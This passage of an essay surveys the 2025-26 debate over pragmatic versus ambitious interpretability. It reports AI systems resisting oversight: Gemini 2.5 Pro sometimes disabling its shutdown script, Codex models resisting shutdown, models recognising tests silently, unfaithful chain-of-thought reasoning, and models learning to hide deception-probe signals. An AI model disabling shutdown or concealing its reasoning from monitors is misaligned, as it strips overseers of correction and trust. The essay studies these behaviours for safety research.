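Google DeepMind recommends prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before trying anything more complicated. In its main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

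According to Wiblin's interview, Nanda was concerned when he first saw this behavior, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read what the model wrote before acting. It reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing the problems it had to solve, or that the script might be a puzzle the user wanted it to investigate. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the model always complied, even when they told it that they would delete it and replace it with a better model.

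The researchers formed a hypothesis from Gemini's reasoning, and the behaviour disappeared when they removed the supposed cause. This gives a causal explanation without using the model's internals. It explains why Gemini resisted shutdown in this setting, but not how a network resolves a conflict between two instructions. The explanation also does not necessarily extend to other models. Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

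The team no longer thinks that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous, so it has widened its scope from work that uses internals to explain behaviour to work that either uses internals or explains behaviour. It says this broader work is no longer mechanistic interpretability. But it also says that SAEs were never reverse-engineering, because they describe representations instead of mechanisms and leave too much error. On that view, much of the field had stopped reverse-engineering networks some time before anyone announced a change.

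### "Aren't you just giving up?"

The team addresses this question in a list of common objections. It answers "Maybe?", then admits that in a strictly technical sense it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It says it feels good about its actual goal, that AGI goes well, and thinks this doesn't require near-complete reverse-engineering.

Google DeepMind's recommendation to others is more modest. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop, but it thinks the next researcher choosing a project will probably do more good with a safety-related proxy task. It says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse-engineering, as opposed to basic science in general.

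Nanda has been blunter in person. In his talk, he said near-complete understanding was useless for the Sonnet 4.5 problem, which was solved with a vector from one pair of prompts. In his summary of the July interview, Wiblin calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and says Nanda had moved from hoping for an enormous but unlikely benefit to expecting a medium but likely one.

He has lowered his expectations for assurance too, and not only from interpretability. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he argues that highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence may be out of reach for any method. He recommends combining many imperfect ones, with interpretability adding a signal whose errors differ from those of the others. If three methods each miss 20% of deceptive behaviour and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss

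$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. If 5% of cases fool all three for the same reason, the combined rate can't fall below 5%, however many similar methods anyone adds. So the case for including interpretability depends less on how accurate it is than on whether it fails in different situations from the rest. Few of the studies described earlier measured that, although Anthropic's work on probes for harmful requests did.

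### Leo Gao's reply

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after the DeepMind post. He says its views are his own and not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

He first argues that understanding mechanisms makes it easier to decide between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. He compares outside testing to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who use one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

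Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that carries over to it. Knowing why a safety method works lets researchers judge which changes would break it. Relying on a method only because it has worked is like fixing software by switching settings until the problem disappears. Gao believes many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

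Unlike Gao, DeepMind's team expects that if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models fairly closely. It also considers studying the newest models a reasonable strategy even if they don't. If Gao is right about how different AGI will be, many proxy tasks will lose their value. But his own programme also depends on transfer, from small sparse models to large dense ones, and there is still little evidence for it.

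Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them as methods improve. Gao sees the main obstacle as social, because a more rigorous paper can look no more impressive than an earlier, less rigorous one. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

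This addresses the objection that nobody can measure progress, but not DeepMind's complaint about SAEs, which also had a metric that kept improving. A higher faithfulness score is better evidence of understanding than a lower reconstruction error, but a researcher still has to argue that the understanding will be useful to someone.

A commenter under the post offered a further reason for ambitious work. Many safety methods find a warning sign and then push against it, for instance by penalising a model whenever a deception probe fires. The model may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. Selecting among finished models by the same sign creates less pressure of this kind than training on it, but some remains. Researchers who understood where the behaviour came from could correct the cause, and the commenter thinks their tools might also be harder to evade. This strikes me as the best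 argument for the ambitious programme, because it identifies a situation in which

 a shallow method would stop working because people relied on it.

The commenter from the previous section, who thinks full understanding is unattainable, also considered the weaker aim of finding good arguments that fall short of proof but are still much more robust than pragmatic methods. Self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make even this hard in practice. If ambitious researchers settle for this aim, the commenter saw no reason to call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

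The rejoinder is convincing against the idea that a person could have a fully reverse-engineered account of a large model. It is less convincing against explaining small models ever more strictly, which is most of what Gao proposes. The commenter also likes most of the ambitious projects, wants them to continue, and thinks many of them are more likely to apply to very different future systems. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether an unreachable goal is a good way to organise research.

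### Amodei's argument from urgency

Short timelines don't settle the dispute, because people have used them to argue for both sides. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for much more interpretability research because powerful AI might arrive within a few years. He thought it was overridingly important to understand what models are thinking and how they work. He also worried that their opacity makes it hard to judge whether AI systems are, or might become, sentient and deserving of rights. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

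Detecting most problems is a weaker aim than assurance, and it doesn't require full reverse-engineering. On this point Amodei and Google DeepMind's team are closer than they sound. They differ over how much to expect from the methods. Amodei saw urgency as a reason to invest in the whole field, while the DeepMind team thinks it favors choosing the parts that can help soon.

### How a proxy can mislead

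Google DeepMind warns that a proxy becomes dangerous when researchers optimise too hard for it. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Suppose this detector catches 95% of deceptive cases that contain an admission and 5% of those that don't. If a share $q$ of cases contain one, the detector catches

$$r = 0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1 - q)$$

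The detector catches 86% of the test cases when 90% of them contain admissions. If a later model makes admissions in only 10% of cases, the same detector catches 14%.

To address this, the team keeps looking for flaws in its own results, tests on different data and replaces any proxy that no longer tracks the real goal. This helps with weaknesses that someone thinks of. The team concedes that even the auditing game was flawed, because the investigators' dataset contained some obviously suspicious documents and part of the success came from an elaborate search for them.

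A related objection is that success on a proxy generalises only under causal assumptions, which researchers seldom state. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make this argument in general terms in the position paper on causality mentioned in the section on probes. In the example, the 14% is correct only if the two detection rates stay the same in the later model. They will if the detector responds only to admissions. If it responds to something that merely accompanies admissions in the test data, the rates in the later model could take any value.

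Nanda gave Wiblin a real example, in which researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit passed a demanding test, because the model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. The researchers seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. Later work found that the edited model could also answer "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. Replacing the fact would explain the train directions but not this mistake, so the edit had probably added a very strong new signal that drowned out the old fact without removing it.

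The distinction matters for safety because people use similar methods to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda thinks these methods mostly suppress the knowledge, and suppressed knowledge is easier to recover than knowledge the model has lost. A proxy task that measures whether the model still answers dangerous questions can't distinguish suppression from loss. Here, knowing more of the mechanism would change decisions such as whether a developer should release the model's weights.

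### Curiosity, and research without a target

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that its style of reasoning steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He suspected that pragmatic interpretability might drift from trying to fix models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

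Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could determine whether a catastrophe happens. Ngo clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He believed that work not grounded in principles might help or harm, and that mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly beneficial to him.

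The DeepMind team partly accepts this objection. It says that the most important insights may well come from undirected exploration, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. Its compromise is to let people follow their curiosity for about two weeks in a promising setting, then look for a task that confirms what they found.

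The DeepMind team's favourite success doesn't fit this advice very well. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help before then. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction associated with the model's usual persona. They then tested, for example, whether strengthening it improves resistance to jailbreaks. DeepMind's researchers say this project might have produced nothing if it had started from proxy tasks. They attribute Lindsey's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to find, and they doubt that most of their readers have the same advantages.

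Christopher Potts of Stanford offers longer-term evidence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For example, the discovery of the attention heads that perform induction led to better designs for a different family of language models, and researchers studying induction did not need to have that application in mind. Such examples show that open-ended work can lead to useful applications, but people choose them in hindsight and leave out the many projects that led nowhere, so they are weak evidence of how often such work succeeds.

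### Whether the field should have changed sooner

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that researchers had spent too long trying to explain AI from the bottom up. Some evidence supports them. Top-down steering and probing were available by 2023, and two years later they outperformed SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts. Nanda's account of early 2024 also suggests that his team could have learned sooner how limited SAEs were.

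Some of the best uses of top-down methods needed models that did not exist in 2023. The study of why Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests, for example, required a model that often recognised when it was being tested. Bottom-up tools also revealed things researchers had not been looking for. While investigating why models invent facts, researchers supervised by the DeepMind team came across SAE latents that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing it is asked about. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline to answer simple questions. The record supports earlier comparison with simple baselines more than it supports never having built the tools.

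### What happens if written reasoning becomes less readable

Much pragmatic work relies on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text is easy to read, and reading it solved the shutdown case, but it can also mislead. Nanda told Wiblin about a study in which models compared two quantities, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then answered the same question with the order reversed. Sometimes they gave contradictory answers and justified each with a plausible selection of facts, without mentioning that the order had influenced them.

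Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that this kind of unfaithfulness is most common on easy tasks, where a model doesn't need to write anything down. It does need to on hard tasks, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence while producing one token. Suppose the limit is 50 steps and a plan takes 1,000, each depending on the last. The model then has to divide the work into at least 20 stretches and pass its intermediate results from one to the next, which an ordinary model does mainly through the text it writes. Google DeepMind researchers measure this limit as "opaque serial depth", roughly how much sequential computation an architecture allows without a readable step.

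The argument has two gaps. It shows that the information must be in the text but not that people can understand it. Current models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and further training could change that. The argument also doesn't cover anything that takes little computation. Recognising a test may need only a few steps, which fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to represent some situations as tests without saying so.

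New architectures could weaken the argument further. In December 2025, Google DeepMind thought that nobody could productively study deception in models that reason in vectors, because it was too uncertain what those models would look like. By June 2026, its researchers were examining a related case, a model that generates text by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing them strictly in order (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). They measured the model's serial depth and how well monitors could follow its reasoning, and they observed it correcting text it had already produced.

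In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability. A monitor that catches less may still catch a good deal, but the report counts against treating readable reasoning as a permanent feature of language models. Reading the reasoning has been a strong baseline partly because models happened to reason legibly. If they stop, techniques that use internals will face a weaker baseline, even if they haven't improved. Researchers would also lose one way to label examples for deception probes, so it would make sense to train and test such probes while researchers can still check them against the written reasoning.

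None of this makes complete circuits easier to find. If models reasoned in vectors instead of text, people would have more hidden computation to explain and less text to help them. Shah and Farquhar expect that if chain-of-thought monitoring fails, their team will next rely on AI control, the practice of restricting and monitoring AI systems on the assumption that they might be misaligned.

### Where the groups stand in 2026

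Google DeepMind has kept to its decision. Shah and Farquhar describe the aim of its interpretability research as a scientific understanding of models that also makes them safer. The team has helped put probes into production and builds agents that report how a training technique changed a model's behaviour. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether bad intent caused it, which it calls model forensics. In this work it looks for causal explanations, mostly without circuits. A key goal for the team is to prepare for models whose reasoning nobody can read, so it may come to depend more on internals than it did in 2025.

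Anthropic has not dropped causal explanation, but it combines several approaches. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described the company's work as laying a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, with superposition as the first obstacle. Anthropic's researchers still publish on attribution graphs and on the reliability of latents. In 2026 they also introduced natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, neither of which traces mechanisms. In several cases, Anthropic uses a quick method to suggest what a model is doing and a slower one to check.

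OpenAI has published some of the most ambitious work, on weight-sparse models, and some of the most practical, on finding the persona behind emergent misalignment. Gao's essay is the clearest defence of the ambitious programme by someone at the company, though he wasn't writing on its behalf.

In *Intentional design*, Goodfire says it wants to use interpretability to guide training, and gives work on reducing hallucinations as an early example. The company says it isn't attached to any particular technique and doesn't plan to write networks by hand or build human rules into them. Its earlier essay *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and predicts that researchers can build understandable systems at the frontier. Goodfire's long-term aim is therefore still ambitious, but the company can make progress toward it whenever an intervention improves training,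 even without a complete account of the network.

Academic researchers hold different positions. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, favours generating and testing explicit hypotheses over training a model to translate activations into language. It plans to evaluate the results on practical problems, including checking whether a chain of thought is faithful and predicting new capabilities during training. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written partly in response to Nanda and Gao, credits the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data but argues that each side misses something important.
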